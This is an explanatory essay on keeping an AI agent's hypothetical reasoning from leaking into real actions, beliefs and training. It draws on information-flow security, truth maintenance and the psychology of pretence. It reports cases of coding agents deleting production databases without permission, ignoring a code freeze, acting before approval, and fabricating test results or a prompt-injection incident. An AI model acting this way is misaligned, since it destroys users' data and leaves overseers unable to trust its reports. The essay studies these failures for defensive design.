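# Keeping an AI system's simulated and counterfactual reasoning out of its real decisions

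## What it means for a simulation not to bind, and what counts as a leak

Simulated reasoning is reasoning about events that have not happened. Counterfactual reasoning concerns what would follow if some fact were different. Any system that plans does a lot of both. A chess program plays out moves it never makes, and a language model may write several paragraphs about a course of action before rejecting it. In each case the system represents something without treating it as true. Such material is hypothetical content, which also includes fiction, role-play and plans still under consideration.

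A simulation does not bind if nothing that happens inside it counts as done. If a system imagines deleting a file, the file still exists, and if it imagines agreeing to a sale, it hasn't agreed to anything. Decision theorists discuss special cases in which a simulated choice arguably should bind. A commitment does bind. It is the step after which an action takes effect outside the system's reasoning and everyone has to treat it as done.

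Few researchers have explicitly studied how to keep hypothetical content from influencing commitments. The most exact tools come from computer security, where researchers have worked since the early 1980s to define what it means for one part of a system not to influence another.

### An agent with access to a database

Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its cloud account, which holds the rented servers and storage its software runs on. The agent can list, back up, resize and delete databases. An employee asks it what would happen if the company deleted the bookings database. The agent should respond with a forecast. This is risky because a good forecast would describe the deletion, perhaps down to the exact command, and the same agent can issue that command.

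Something close to the bad outcome has already happened, though nobody had asked a hypothetical question. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports an account by Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, a small maker of car rental software. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the firm's production database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider.

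*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model with an ordinary program around it. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools, such as a function that deletes a database. The model answers with either prose or a request for a tool call. Both are sequences of tokens, the word fragments in which such models write, and the program tells them apart by their structure. If the program executes the request, it adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final reply. The conversation is the agent's working memory. Many agents also keep notes that they read in later sessions.

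In the formal version, a tool is a function that takes the current state of the outside data and returns a new state along with a result. Querying the model doesn't change the outside data, so the program has a sharp boundary between thinking and doing. The model can write fifty pages about deleting the bookings database without affecting it. The database is deleted only when the program runs the tool, which is the commitment in the running example. There is no such boundary on the model's side, where a description of a deletion and a request for one differ in format but are generated from the same context.

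### Two errors and three routes

An agent can confuse the hypothetical and the real in either direction. In a simulated-as-real error, it acts on hypothetical content, stores it or learns from it as if it were fact or instruction. The cloud agent makes this error if it works through the imagined deletion and then calls the delete function. In a real-as-simulated error, the agent acts on a real target because it believes, or uses the excuse, that the target is part of a simulation. The cloud agent would make this error if it deleted the live bookings database because it thought the whole account was a training exercise.

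The PocketOS deletion is closer to the real-as-simulated error. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch, and that it wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only "staging", the test copy that developers keep separate from the live system. A staging copy is not strictly a simulation, but it serves a similar purpose because developers can break it without doing much harm. The agent's explanation calls for some caution, since it was written at Crane's request and a model can give a plausible account of its reasons whether or not those reasons led to the act.

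Training an agent to regard vivid scenarios as stories can keep it from mistaking simulations for reality, but may also make it slower to notice when a scenario is real. An agent that treats every scenario as real, however, will be of little use for planning.

Hypothetical content can cause harm through actions, stored beliefs and learned dispositions. The most direct route is action, as when the agent deletes the database, and the harm is immediate. A stored belief can cause harm even if the database is intact. Suppose the agent writes "bookings database deleted" in its notes, forgets that this was a supposition, and the next week tells a colleague that the bookings are gone. People may now act on the false report, and the note can cause more harm each time someone reads it. A learned disposition can form if the company or the model's developer later trains the model on transcripts in which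 imagined deletions earned praise for thoroughness. The model may then become readier to delete things in conversations unrelated to the original question, and every copy of the model would have the same disposition.

### Why total isolation fails

Sealing a simulation off completely, so that nothing in it can reach the agent's actions, memory or training, removes the danger but also the reason for running it. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete an old database, and it runs a simulation to find out what depends on that database. The simulation might show that nothing does, or that the billing system would fail within the hour. If the agent has to make the same choice in both cases, the simulation can't help it decide.

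von Csefalvay (2025), in *Between the motion and the act*, makes the constructive case for a connection. He works in computational epidemiology, where, as he describes it, modellers ran their simulations, produced reports and hoped that someone would read them. He proposes instead that swarms of simulating agents pass their findings directly to agents that can act. A simulation of a supply chain that converges on a weak shipping route would alert an agent able to do something about it. He grants that this raises the problem of keeping simulated worlds consistent with the actual one, and he is cheerful about engineers solving it. His case for the connection holds up better than his confidence about the engineering, since an essay that sketches the link does not yet specify what may travel along it.

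The agent needs a permitted channel through which the designers intend a limited result of the simulation, such as predicted outcomes and their values, to inform the real choice. For the cloud agent, this result might be a short record of the number of bookings lost, the hours of downtime and the estimated cost. A leak is any influence that hypothetical content has by another route on a real action, a stored belief or a learned disposition.

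### Noninterference and delimited release

Computer security has an exact definition of total isolation. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) models a computer as a machine shared by several users, who issue commands and see outputs. One group of users, A, does not interfere with another group, B, if A's commands have no effect on what B can see. This means that for every possible history of commands, removing all of A's commands and running the machine again would leave B's output unchanged.

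In their example, the commands to create, write, modify and delete a file do not interfere with a certain user, and the file did not exist at the start. That user will then always get the reply that the file does not exist, whatever anyone else has done. SRI, the research institute where both authors worked, counts the theory among the most influential in the study of computer security.

If simulated steps take the place of group A's commands and the agent's real actions take the place of B's output, then removing every simulated step from the history must leave the real actions unchanged. This requirement describes the sealed simulation again, so it has the same defect.

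Security researchers faced a similar difficulty, because useful programs release a little of the information they protect. When a login page rejects a wrong password, the person guessing learns that the password is something else. When a payroll program publishes the average salary, it reveals something about each salary in that average. Both programs fail the noninterference test, although hardly anyone would call them insecure.

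*A Model for Delimited Information Release* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2004) proposes a weaker condition. The programmer marks certain expressions as "escape hatches", whose values the program may reveal. The program satisfies delimited release if any two starting memory states that agree on all public data and on the value of every escape hatch lead to the same public results. Secrets can therefore affect the public results only through the values of the escape hatches.

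In the salary example, suppose two employees earn 2 and 3 in one state of memory, and 3 and 2 in the other. The average is 2.5 both times, so a program that averages the original salaries publishes the same figure. A dishonest programmer can first overwrite every salary with the first employee's and then publish the "average", which is 2 in one state and 3 in the other. Sabelfeld and Myers call this a laundering attack, because the official channel carries information it was not meant to carry. The program fails their condition because its outputs differ even though the original salaries have the same average in both states.

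These examples concern leaks of private information. The danger with a simulation is that information unfit to guide action will influence what the agent does, which security researchers treat as a question of integrity. The basic rule is that low-integrity data should not influence actions that need higher-integrity inputs, which *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep information across tasks, traces to the computer scientist Kenneth Biba. Noninterference also covers integrity if "secret" is replaced with "untrusted". In *Declassification*, a survey of controlled release, Sabelfeld and Sands call the integrity counterpart of releasing a secret "endorsement". The permitted channel is an endorsement in this sense because it allows the agent to act on one small part of a simulation.

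Costa and colleagues also found full noninterference too restrictive for agents. To protect secrets, they use a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which limits direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tool calls. This is reasonable against many practical attacks on confidentiality, but it would not be enough for simulations, where the agent's choice of action is what needs protection.

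### A criterion for leaks

None of these papers applies delimited release to an agent's simulations, and the adaptation that follows is the present text's own. Let r be the real state, including the agent's instructions and everything it has observed. Let h be the hypothetical content, and s(h) the permitted summary of it. There is no leak into action if, for any two pieces of hypothetical content h and h′ and every real action a:

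s(h) = s(h′) implies P(a | r, h) = P(a | r, h′)

When two simulations deliver the same permitted result, or summary, in the same real situation, the agent must be as likely to take any given action after one as after the other. A simulation may therefore change what the agent does only by changing the summary.

The condition concerns probabilities because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions on different runs. *HyperPCTL* (2018), a paper on a logic for checking probabilistic systems, describes a precedent from security, a form of noninterference in which every observable pattern of behaviour must have the same probability from any two starting points that look alike to the observer.

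In an example with invented numbers, the cloud agent receives the question about the bookings database, and a tester prepares two simulations of the deletion. Both predict the loss of 40,000 bookings and six hours of downtime, and these two figures are the whole permitted summary. One simulation gives them in two dry sentences. The other narrates the agent opening the console, entering the command, watching the progress bar and reading the confirmation. The tester runs the agent many times with each version, keeping everything else in the transcript the same. The agent deletes the real database in 1% of runs after the plain simulation and in 6% after the vivid one. Because the permitted summaries are identical, this difference is a leak of 5 percentage points.

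The remaining 1% is also a failure, since the employee only asked a question. We can't tell from this comparison whether it comes from ordinary unreliability or from a leak that both simulations share. It would help to test a third version in which the agent receives only the two figures and no simulated deletion. If the agent never deletes the database in that version, the leak is 1 percentage point for the plain simulation and 6 for the vivid one.

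Leaks of this size are easy to miss. Twenty runs of the vivid version still have a 29% chance of showing no deletions. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 6% rate, by the usual statistical standard, a tester needs a little over 200 runs of each version. No tester can demonstrate that the two rates are exactly equal, so someone has to set a tolerance. A five-point difference might be acceptable for choosing the colour of a chart, but plainly not for deleting a company's records.

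The same comparison extends to the other two routes. For stored belief, the tester compares what the agent writes to memory as fact, instead of its actions. Two simulations with the same summary should leave the agent with the same beliefs about the real database, apart from a clearly marked record of what it imagined. For a learned disposition, the tester trains two copies of the model on material that differs only in its hypothetical content outside the permitted summary, then compares how the copies behave on new tasks. That experiment takes far more resources, and its result would depend on which new tasks the tester thought to try.

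### What a score of zero can hide

An agent can pass this test and still do great harm, most simply when a simulation's summary is wrong. Suppose both simulations falsely predict that nothing depends on the bookings database. The employee then tells the agent to clear out whatever is unused, and it deletes the database in 90% of runs after either simulation. The leak is zero because the deletion rate is the same in both cases, but the agent has still deleted a database that was in use. The false prediction caused this, so a better barrier between simulation and action would not have helped.

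A badly chosen channel can let every agent pass the test. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that an escape hatch only defines which secrets count as indistinguishable. If a programmer marks a reversibly scrambled version of a secret as releasable, the program can print the secret itself and still satisfy delimited release. Similarly, if the summary contains the full text of the simulation, no two different simulations share a summary, so the condition holds for any agent, including one that carries out everything it simulates.

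Narrowing the channel helps, but its size is a poor measure of safety. Costa and colleagues let an isolated language model read untrusted material and answer in a restricted form. A yes-or-no answer, for example, limits the material's influence to one bit. A security policy may then accept the answer as a basis for action. But if the question is whether to delete a database, one bit is enough to cause the deletion. For the cloud agent, a summary of losses and downtime is safer than one that ends with a recommendation, even if the recommendation is shorter.

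Repeated queries can also leak far more than a single one. Sabelfeld and Myers describe an electronic wallet that reveals only whether it holds enough money for a purchase. A program that repeats the query with suitably chosen prices can work out the whole balance bit by bit. An agent allowed unlimited yes-or-no queries to a simulation could reconstruct most of its content in the same way.

The opposite mistake is to leave something out of the summary that the agent ought to know. If the vivid simulation mentions that payroll reads from the bookings database, but the summary has no place for dependencies, an agent that becomes more careful after reading the simulation will be counted as leaking. The sensible response in that case is to widen the summary. So a measured leak is a reason to check what information carried over from the simulation, and only sometimes a reason to block it.

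The test also does not measure whether an agent is mistaken about what is real. An agent that believes the live account is a test copy may delete the database equally often after every simulation, and the score is again zero unless the hypothetical content caused that belief. This has been a practical concern since the intrusions into real systems in 2026. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), OpenAI's model often described the same targets as real at some points of a run and as simulated at others. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that most of the models it tested suggested, in a majority of samples, that internet services they reached might be simulated. Those tests did take place in simulated environments, so the suspicion was often correct, but they still show that an agent's view of what is real can shift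 within a single task.

### Replies as real actions

So far "action" has meant a tool call. Costa and colleagues likewise treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so their system can check its security rules just before each tool call. They add that where treating replies this way is not appropriate, the system can check after every step the agent proposes. It often won't be appropriate for hypothetical content, because a reply reaches a real person even when it is labeled as fiction.

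*Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026), a paper on models that claim abilities they lack, reports that in a scenario set on a flight, xAI's model Grok consistently narrated physical care in the first person, such as applying a cold compress. The compress was imaginary, but a real passenger who read such a message might wait for help that was not coming.

The cloud agent can do the same kind of harm without touching its tools. If its simulation appears on the employee's screen as "I have deleted the bookings database", someone may start an emergency recovery or telephone the customers. Replies have to be allowed to contain more of the simulation than tool calls, since the employee asked for it and should get it in some detail. But the reply must also state, where the reader will not miss it, that none of it has happened.

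## Architectures that keep suppositions apart from beliefs

The cloud agent needs a way to reason about what would happen if a database were deleted without recording that it is gone. Most children do something similar when they begin to pretend, before they turn two, and psychologists have proposed several mental architectures that could explain it. By the 1980s, AI researchers had built explicit mechanisms of this kind into reasoning programs. The programs are a better guide to what a design guarantees because anyone can check their rules, whereas psychologists have to infer the mind's rules from behaviour.

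### Decoupled representations

A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone still knows that it is a banana. Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, asks why such games don't corrupt what the child knows. If her mind linked its symbol for telephones to the banana in the same way as it links the symbol to real telephones, bananas would count as telephones, and each further game would make the symbol vaguer. Leslie calls this "representational abuse". It would also end the game, since a child can't pretend that something is a telephone if she thinks it is one. Watching other people pretend would cause similar trouble, because a child who took her mother's conversation with a banana at face value would learn something false about bananas or about her mother.

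Leslie proposes that the mind handles pretence by decoupling, in which it copies an ordinary representation, such as "this is a banana", and puts the copy in something like quotation marks. Because quoting a sentence doesn't assert it, the mind can change the copy to "this banana is a telephone" without altering the original, which continues to guide behaviour. The full representation also records who is pretending.

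Children don't need special rules to draw conclusions from what they pretend. In Leslie's example, a child pretends that an empty cup contains tea and turns it over. She knows that an upturned container spills its contents and that spilt liquid wets the table. If she applies this knowledge to the pretend tea, her conclusion that the table is wet is also part of the pretence. Leslie's principle is that a rule applied to a decoupled input, such as the pretend tea, must give a decoupled output, while a rule applied to an ordinary input must give an ordinary output.

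One part of the example can still cause a real action. The term for turning the cup over is both a step in the inference and a command to the child's arm, and Leslie notes that she can really turn the cup over as long as this term is not decoupled. This is harmless with an empty cup, but if the cloud agent's delete command were not decoupled, it could cause a real deletion.

### The possible world box

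Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, propose a separate store for suppositions instead of quotation marks. They draw the mind as a set of boxes, each standing for a role that representations play rather than a place in the brain. Representations in the Belief Box guide action as fact, while those in the Possible World Box describe how things would be if some premise were true. Both boxes use the same code, and the same inference machinery works on both.

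When someone starts to pretend, the premise goes into the Possible World Box together with everything the person believes, except the beliefs that conflict with it. A mechanism that Nichols and Stich call the UpDater filters those out. The same mechanism revises ordinary beliefs, as when a parent who thinks the baby is asleep hears a teddy bear hit the floor. To imagine the deletion, the cloud agent would leave out "customers can look up their bookings" and keep "billing runs at midnight". Nichols and Stich admit that they have no idea how the UpDater works. To explain it, they would have to solve the frame problem, the old difficulty of specifying which beliefs a new fact leaves unchanged.

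Nichols and Stich are more specific about how pretence affects behaviour. In their account, nothing in the Possible World Box drives action directly. Instead, the person comes to believe that if the premise were true, certain other things would be true, and she has a real desire to behave somewhat as she would in that case. In one scenario, students pretended to be at home alone and to hear a suspicious noise in the basement. As part of the pretence, one picked up a telephone and dialled 911, the American emergency number, but her beliefs about the real police led her to take precautions so that the call would not go through.

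Nichols and Stich contrast this with a design they tentatively attribute to Robert Gordon and John Barker, in which the premise goes straight into the Belief Box as an "imaginary belief" and the person carries out whatever decision results. If the premise is that there is a burglar in the basement, the person decides to call the police. That design would need another part to explain the student's precautions.

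The direct evidence that people keep pretence and belief apart varies in quality. Nichols and Stich had ten college students act out various scenes, and the students who had pretended to be in a restaurant all denied ever thinking that they were really in one. This is weak evidence, because few people would say otherwise on camera and the exercise was only meant to collect examples. Nichols and Stich also cite a more telling experiment by Gopnik and Slaughter. Three- and four-year-olds remembered what they had pretended earlier almost without error, but most of the three-year-olds could not report what they had earlier falsely believed. People seem to remember a pretence as a pretence, but may keep no record of a false belief once they have corrected it.

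Friedman and Leslie (2007) trace a long debate over Leslie's claim that children need an innate concept of pretending, both to pretend and to recognise pretence in others. For an engineer, the more important difference is how the theories mark a representation as pretend. Leslie attaches the mark to the representation itself, so the two can move together. An item in the Possible World Box is marked only by being in the box. If a fault moved "there is a burglar in the basement" into the Belief Box, nothing in the item would show that it had come from a game.

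### The scope of information

Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Consider the Source*, treat pretence as one case of a wider problem they call the scope problem. Much of what people know holds only at a certain time or place, or according to a certain person. For example, a hunter who poisons his arrows with beetle larvae has to know where the right beetles live and how long the poison lasts. Inference makes the problem worse, because one false item can combine with others to produce more false ones. Cosmides and Tooby compare this to a running total in which one wrong entry makes every later total wrong.

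In the simplest kind of mind, all stored information guides behaviour. Such a mind doesn't need to label information as true, and it replaces outdated information without marking it false. Cosmides and Tooby think people still work this way by default. They call information "architecturally true" if the system lets it move freely and combine with any other information. Scope operators, such as "suppose that", "in autumn" and "Clifford claims that", restrict that freedom. Each opens its own level, and the mind can draw inferences within a level but not across levels. A person can therefore reason from "students believe I am out" without contradicting "I am in my office".

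A supposition can guide action without becoming a belief. People act as if a leopard were hiding in the shadows while knowing that there may be none. A supposition can also be "discharged", meaning that its restriction is lifted, when evidence shows it to be true or someone makes it true. Cosmides and Tooby imagine an early human hunting a monkey that could escape along a branch into the next tree. He supposes that he breaks the branch first, works out that the monkey would then be trapped, and turns the chain of suppositions into a plan. The steps of a good simulation can also serve as instructions, so the hunter needs a separate decision to begin. Otherwise he would carry out every simulation that succeeded.

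Their evolutionary argument is weaker than their analysis of the problem. They argue that because humans use so much local information, they must have evolved machinery to track its scope. That is a reason to look for such machinery, but it doesn't show that the machinery takes the form they describe.

### Where the separation fails in people

Maintaining source tags takes effort, and Cosmides and Tooby expect the mind to drop them once a fact seems well enough established. Hardly anyone remembers who told them that apples are edible. Dropping tags is efficient, but if the source turns out to be wrong, the person can no longer find and correct everything that rested on it. Untagged information also counts as true by default, so an item that loses its tag becomes a belief. An engineer could reverse this default so that an agent treats untagged items as unverified. Cosmides and Tooby consider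 it wasteful for an evolved mind to tag every truth as true, but the extra tags may be worthwhile in an agent that can delete a company's records.

Cosmides and Tooby also cite an experiment by Gerrig and Prentice, whose subjects read a story containing false statements such as "Most forms of mental illness are contagious" and then judged whether various statements were true in the real world. The subjects judged statements faster when they conflicted with general knowledge than when they agreed with it, and faster still when the context suggested that the questions came from the story. They infer that the mind stores the false statements separately, with a tag for their source. Reaction times are indirect evidence, since people may also reject a startling falsehood quickly because it stands out.

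Imagining an event can affect the body even when the person doesn't believe it is happening. Nichols and Stich describe a four-year-old who refused to pretend that a monster was coming because it was "too scary". They also cite research by David Buss and colleagues, in which men who imagined their partner having sex with someone else showed a significant rise in heart rate. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the philosopher Tamar Gendler argues that such automatic responses also shape behavior. She cites experiments in which people were reluctant to eat sugar from a bottle after putting a cyanide label on it themselves, even though they knew what was in it.

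Some of this may come with having a permitted channel at all. Bence Nanay holds that people often decide by comparing imagined outcomes. In a discussion of his view on The Brains Blog, one commenter argued that people register the value of an outcome through feeling, and that feelings respond to things that resemble perceptions. If so, a person may have to imagine an outcome vividly enough to feel something before she can judge it. The racing heart would then be part of how imagination informs the decision, although it could also push her towards an act that the predicted outcome does not justify.

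People may also have to work out afterwards whether they saw something or only imagined it. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye called this task reality monitoring in a 1981 paper of that name. On their account, people mostly judge a memory's origin by its qualities rather than by a stored label. A memory probably came from perception if it has plenty of sensory detail and a definite time and place, and from imagination if it has traces of the mental work that produced it. These clues can mislead, so people may later mistake a vivid, effortless fantasy for something that happened.

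Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming studied the same confusion during perception in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023). Participants imagined a pattern of tilted stripes while watching visual noise, and the researchers sometimes faded in a real pattern. Each person had only one critical trial, because people who learn that real patterns may appear start to look for them. The results favoured a model in which imagined and real signals mix, and a person judges the pattern real if the combined signal crosses a threshold. Under this model, strong imagery can be mistaken for perception. The cloud agent that deletes more often after a vivid simulation than after a plain one would be making a similar mistake, although the cause may differ.

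### Assumption-based truth maintenance

A reasoning program can avoid relying on clues if it records what every conclusion depends on. Programs that do this are called truth maintenance systems. The earlier ones marked each statement as either believed or not believed and required all believed statements to be consistent, so a program could examine only one set of assumptions at a time. Its only direct way to change an assumption was to introduce a contradiction that it could never remove, so even considering an alternative permanently changed the program's stored information.

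de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, removed this difficulty by giving every statement a label that lists the sets of assumptions under which it holds. A separate problem solver does the thinking. Whenever it draws an inference, it reports the conclusion and the statements it used, and de Kleer calls this report a justification. The truth maintenance system then works out the labels. A statement n holds under a set of assumptions E if it follows from E together with all the justifications J recorded so far:

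E, J ⊢ n

Four statements show how this works for the bookings database. The agent has read in the company's records that billing uses the database, and is considering a deletion tonight.

| Statement | How it enters | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Billing reads from the bookings database | Premise | { { } } |
| The agent deletes the database tonight | Supposed, under assumption D | { {D} } |
| Tonight's billing run fails | Inferred from the two statements above | { {D} } |
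| Tonight's billing run succeeds | Supposed, under assumption S | { {S} } |

Each inner set is a combination of assumptions sufficient to establish the statement. The first statement has an empty inner set because it needs no assumptions, so the system accepts it outright. The inferred failure depends on the premise, which needs no assumptions, and on the deletion, which needs D, so the system labels the failure with D. Every further conclusion the agent draws from the failure also carries D, unless the agent can reach that conclusion without assuming D.

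The last two statements contradict each other. The problem solver reports this, and the system records {D, S} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't all hold together. It then excludes every larger set that contains both. It does not have to give up either D or S, so the agent can still work out what would follow from the deletion and, separately, from a successful billing run, as long as it never relies on both at once.

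Suppose the agent also considers an outage at the cloud provider, assumption O, which would stop billing too. The label for the failure becomes { {D}, {O} }. The system leaves out {D, O} because either assumption alone is enough. To find out whether billing fails in a given scenario, the system only has to check whether the scenario's assumptions include one of the listed sets.

de Kleer distinguishes the thing assumed from the decision to assume it. In the example, D stands for the decision to suppose a deletion, and the statement that the deletion happens rests on it. If someone really deletes the database and the agent observes this, the statement gains a justification that needs no assumptions. Its label becomes { { } }, and so does the label for the billing failure. The system then also rules out S. This corresponds to the discharge that Cosmides and Tooby describe, and here the rules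 are precise enough to check.

The method came out of practical work on finding faults in electronic circuits. An earlier program of de Kleer's assumed that every component worked, predicted the measurements, and traced any contradiction back to the components that could have caused it. Such a program needs to hold incompatible predictions at once, and it must not treat the assumption that a component works as an established fact.

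### Contexts in logic and look-ahead in Soar

John McCarthy proposed making contexts objects that logical statements can refer to. In his notation, ist(c, p) means that the statement p is true in the context c. For example, "Holmes is a detective" can be true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories even though Holmes never existed. Ramanathan Guha developed the idea in his 1991 doctoral thesis and applied it to Cyc, a very large hand-built store of everyday knowledge. Explicit "lifting" rules govern which statements may pass from one context to another. For the cloud agent, one such rule could turn "billing fails" in the imagined context into "billing would fail if the database were deleted" in the real one.

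Soar, an architecture for general problem solving that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described in 1987, can use a temporary workspace to look ahead. When it can't choose between several possible steps, it sets up a subgoal, tries the steps on an internal copy of the situation and evaluates the results. It then returns a preference for one step to the main problem and discards the workspace. The preference carries little information out of the simulation, but Soar can also store a rule that reproduces it when a similar choice comes up. If the look-ahead relied on a wrong model of the world, the rule can preserve the mistake after the simulation ends.

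### What explicit tags guarantee, and their cost

A system that reasons needs both a provenance tag, which records whether an item was observed, told to the system, inferred, supposed or simulated, and an assumption label, which records what the item depends on. For example, if an agent imagines a deletion and infers "tonight's billing run fails", the tag "inferred" alone would not show that the conclusion depends on the imagined deletion.

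If labels are complete, reasoning alone can't turn a conclusion that depends on a supposition into an outright belief. Labels are complete when every supposition enters under its own assumption and every inference lists all the statements it used. But even complete labels don't stop the surrounding program from acting on a supposition. If the program executes a correctly labelled delete command without checking the label, it still deletes the database, so the check has to come before execution. Language models offer no comparable guarantee even about belief, because nothing forces the text they generate to carry such labels.

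The labels also record only what the agent used to derive a conclusion, not what led it to look for that conclusion. After imagining the deletion, the agent may inspect the database's permissions and later act on what it finds. Each finding is a real observation that needs no assumptions, but the agent would not have looked without the simulation. De Kleer addresses a related problem inside the program. He requires the problem solver to report all its control decisions to the truth maintenance system, because trouble arises when it makes a choice based on labels and assumptions without reporting it.

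The number of possible combinations doubles with each new assumption, so twenty assumptions allow a little over a million sets. The system avoids listing them all by keeping only the smallest set that supports each statement and discarding contradictory ones, but labels can still become long. De Kleer also warns that his method suits tasks that call for all the solutions, and that finding just one takes extra work to control. Most agents need only one safe plan. Paulokat (1992), in *(A)TMS in Expert Systems*, reports from a workshop that, despite the promise of the theory, many practical problems arose when people tried to join these systems to problem solvers. Fehrer (1996), in *A Unifying Logical Framework for Reason Maintenance*, shows how to describe the problem solver and the record-keeper within a single logic of labelled statements, so that one can at least reason about the two together.

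### How tags go wrong

The system can't check whether an item was tagged correctly when it came in. de Kleer's truth maintenance system treats statements as symbols without internal structure, so it can't detect that one of them describes a deletion. If the problem solver mistakenly enters the supposition "the agent deletes the database tonight" as a premise, the system adds it to the outright beliefs. The mistake is hard to undo, because that set only grows. The agent can also make the opposite mistake and file a real alarm from the live database under the assumption that it is running a drill. The alarm then holds only within the drill, and the agent may carry on with a real deletion.

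A conclusion can lose its tag if the problem solver doesn't report every premise it used. Suppose it infers the billing failure from the imagined deletion and the company's records, but reports only the records. Given that report, the truth maintenance system will correctly calculate that the failure depends on no assumptions, and the agent will believe that billing will fail tonight. An ordinary text-processing step could cause the same error by copying a sentence out of a simulation without its heading.

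Summaries can merge items with different sources. Suppose an agent shortens its notes to "Billing depends on the bookings database and will fail tonight." The first half came from the company's records and the second from the simulation. If the whole sentence gets the tag "observed", the agent will treat the imagined failure as real. If it gets the tag "simulated", the agent will stop believing that billing depends on the database, and may later delete the database as unused. It would be safer to keep the two claims as separate entries, or to write the second as a conditional, such as "Billing depends on the bookings database, and would fail tonight if the database were deleted."

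## How language-model agents come to act on what they imagined

A language model has no separate store for suppositions. When the cloud agent considers deleting the bookings database, it works from a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the employee's question, the results of earlier tool calls, any documentation the agent has opened and everything it has written so far. The real list of databases may be only a few lines away from an example command in a manual and an imagined error message. The model can draw on any of this to produce the next token.

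The surrounding program puts markers around each message to show whether the developer, the user, a tool or the model produced it. Many models also write their chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action, between separate markers. But these markers are tokens too, and the model learns how to treat the text that follows each one only from training. It may treat the text correctly almost always, but no rule guarantees this. The markers also don't distinguish between a guess, a plan and a firm conclusion in the same stretch of the model's writing.

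Unless someone has added a further check, the program that runs the agent executes any correctly formatted tool call, whether the text before it described a decision or a thought experiment.

Mixing the real and the imagined in this way is useful. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small models on sequences of numbers and asked them what would have happened if one value had been different. In their main task each outcome y depends on an input x, a rate β and some noise u that is particular to that case:

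y = βx + u

To answer a counterfactual question, a model must work out u, the unexplained part of the real case, and carry it over to the imagined one. Suppose storage costs $20 per terabyte, and last month's bill for 10 terabytes was $230. The unexplained part is $30, so the bill for 4 terabytes would have been $80 plus $30, or $110. A model that ignored the real bill would answer $80. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, did this well. The ability depended on attention, the component that lets a model copy information from earlier in the sequence, and versions without it did not learn the task.

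Miller and colleagues did not test actions, but their result shows why designers can't simply isolate the imagined part of the text. A forecast has to draw on the facts before it, and the same mechanism lets a later tool call draw on anything in the forecast, including its hypothetical parts.

### An imagined state taken as observed

*Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database concerns Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that works through typed commands. In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked it to rename a directory and move the contents into a new sub-directory. According to a news report reproduced in the database, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename the directory it was working in, and proposed creating the new directory and then moving the files. The command to create the directory failed, but the agent moved the files anyway. Slashdot explains that each file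 took the name of the missing folder and overwrote the one before it, so only the last file survived.

The new directory existed only in the agent's plan, so this was a simulated-as-real error. It was also a leak if the agent received an error message after the failed command, because it then acted on the result its plan predicted instead of the one it observed. If no error message came back, the agent made an ordinary mistake that a person could also have made. In its own review, Gemini wrote that the command had "likely failed silently", but it wrote this after the files were gone, so its explanation can't settle the question. Either way, listing the directory before moving anything would have revealed the problem.

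Agents have also reported results that seem to have no source. In *Antigravity bug*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes an agent that reported that a new component had passed all its tests. The user then found that the component did not exist in any saved version of the code. A fault in the tool might explain the missing files, but it would not so easily explain passing results from tests that had nothing to run on.

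A person can also act on an observation that an agent invented. *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh*t Up*, by therealjhuber, recounts a session in which Claude reported a prompt injection, meaning text planted to give an agent unauthorised instructions. Claude said it had not run the planted command and asked what to do next. The user chose to investigate, then became suspicious and asked whether the incident was real. Claude searched the files, found no match and replied that it had invented the whole thing. The search is better evidence than the admission, since anyone with the files could repeat it. The false report only took up some of the user's attention, but a person who believed it might have shut down a working system.

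### A planned step issued as a live call

An agent can also plan a step correctly, recognise that it should wait, and carry out the step anyway. A post on Google's developer forum, *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, describes an agent that wrote in its reasoning that it was awaiting the user's confirmation, then edited the file before the user replied. When the user asked why, the agent wrote that it had bundled the explanation and the action together.

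A language-model agent can act before it gets permission because the model can write the request and the tool call in the same message, and the program will execute the call without waiting for a reply. To wait, the model has to end its message before writing the call. An agent that has just described an edit in detail has already written most of the text the call needs.

Much of the best-known deletion by an AI agent in 2025 was more ordinary than the out-of-control agent often described. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports his claim that the agent deleted a database although he had told it not to change any code without permission. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than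 1,196 company profiles. The agent had also ignored a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

In 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent explains that it saw what looked like an empty database and ran a command that pushes changes to a database's structure. It said it thought this was safe because another tool had reported "No changes detected". If that is accurate, the agent made a bad forecast and disobeyed an instruction, which it could have done even if it kept its simulations perfectly separate from its decisions. As in the PocketOS case, the explanation is weak evidence, since the agent gave it only when questioned afterwards.

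The mistake did far more damage because the preview and live versions of the app used the same database, which SaaStr had not realised. Even a step intended as a trial would therefore have affected real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database (Fortune, 2025).

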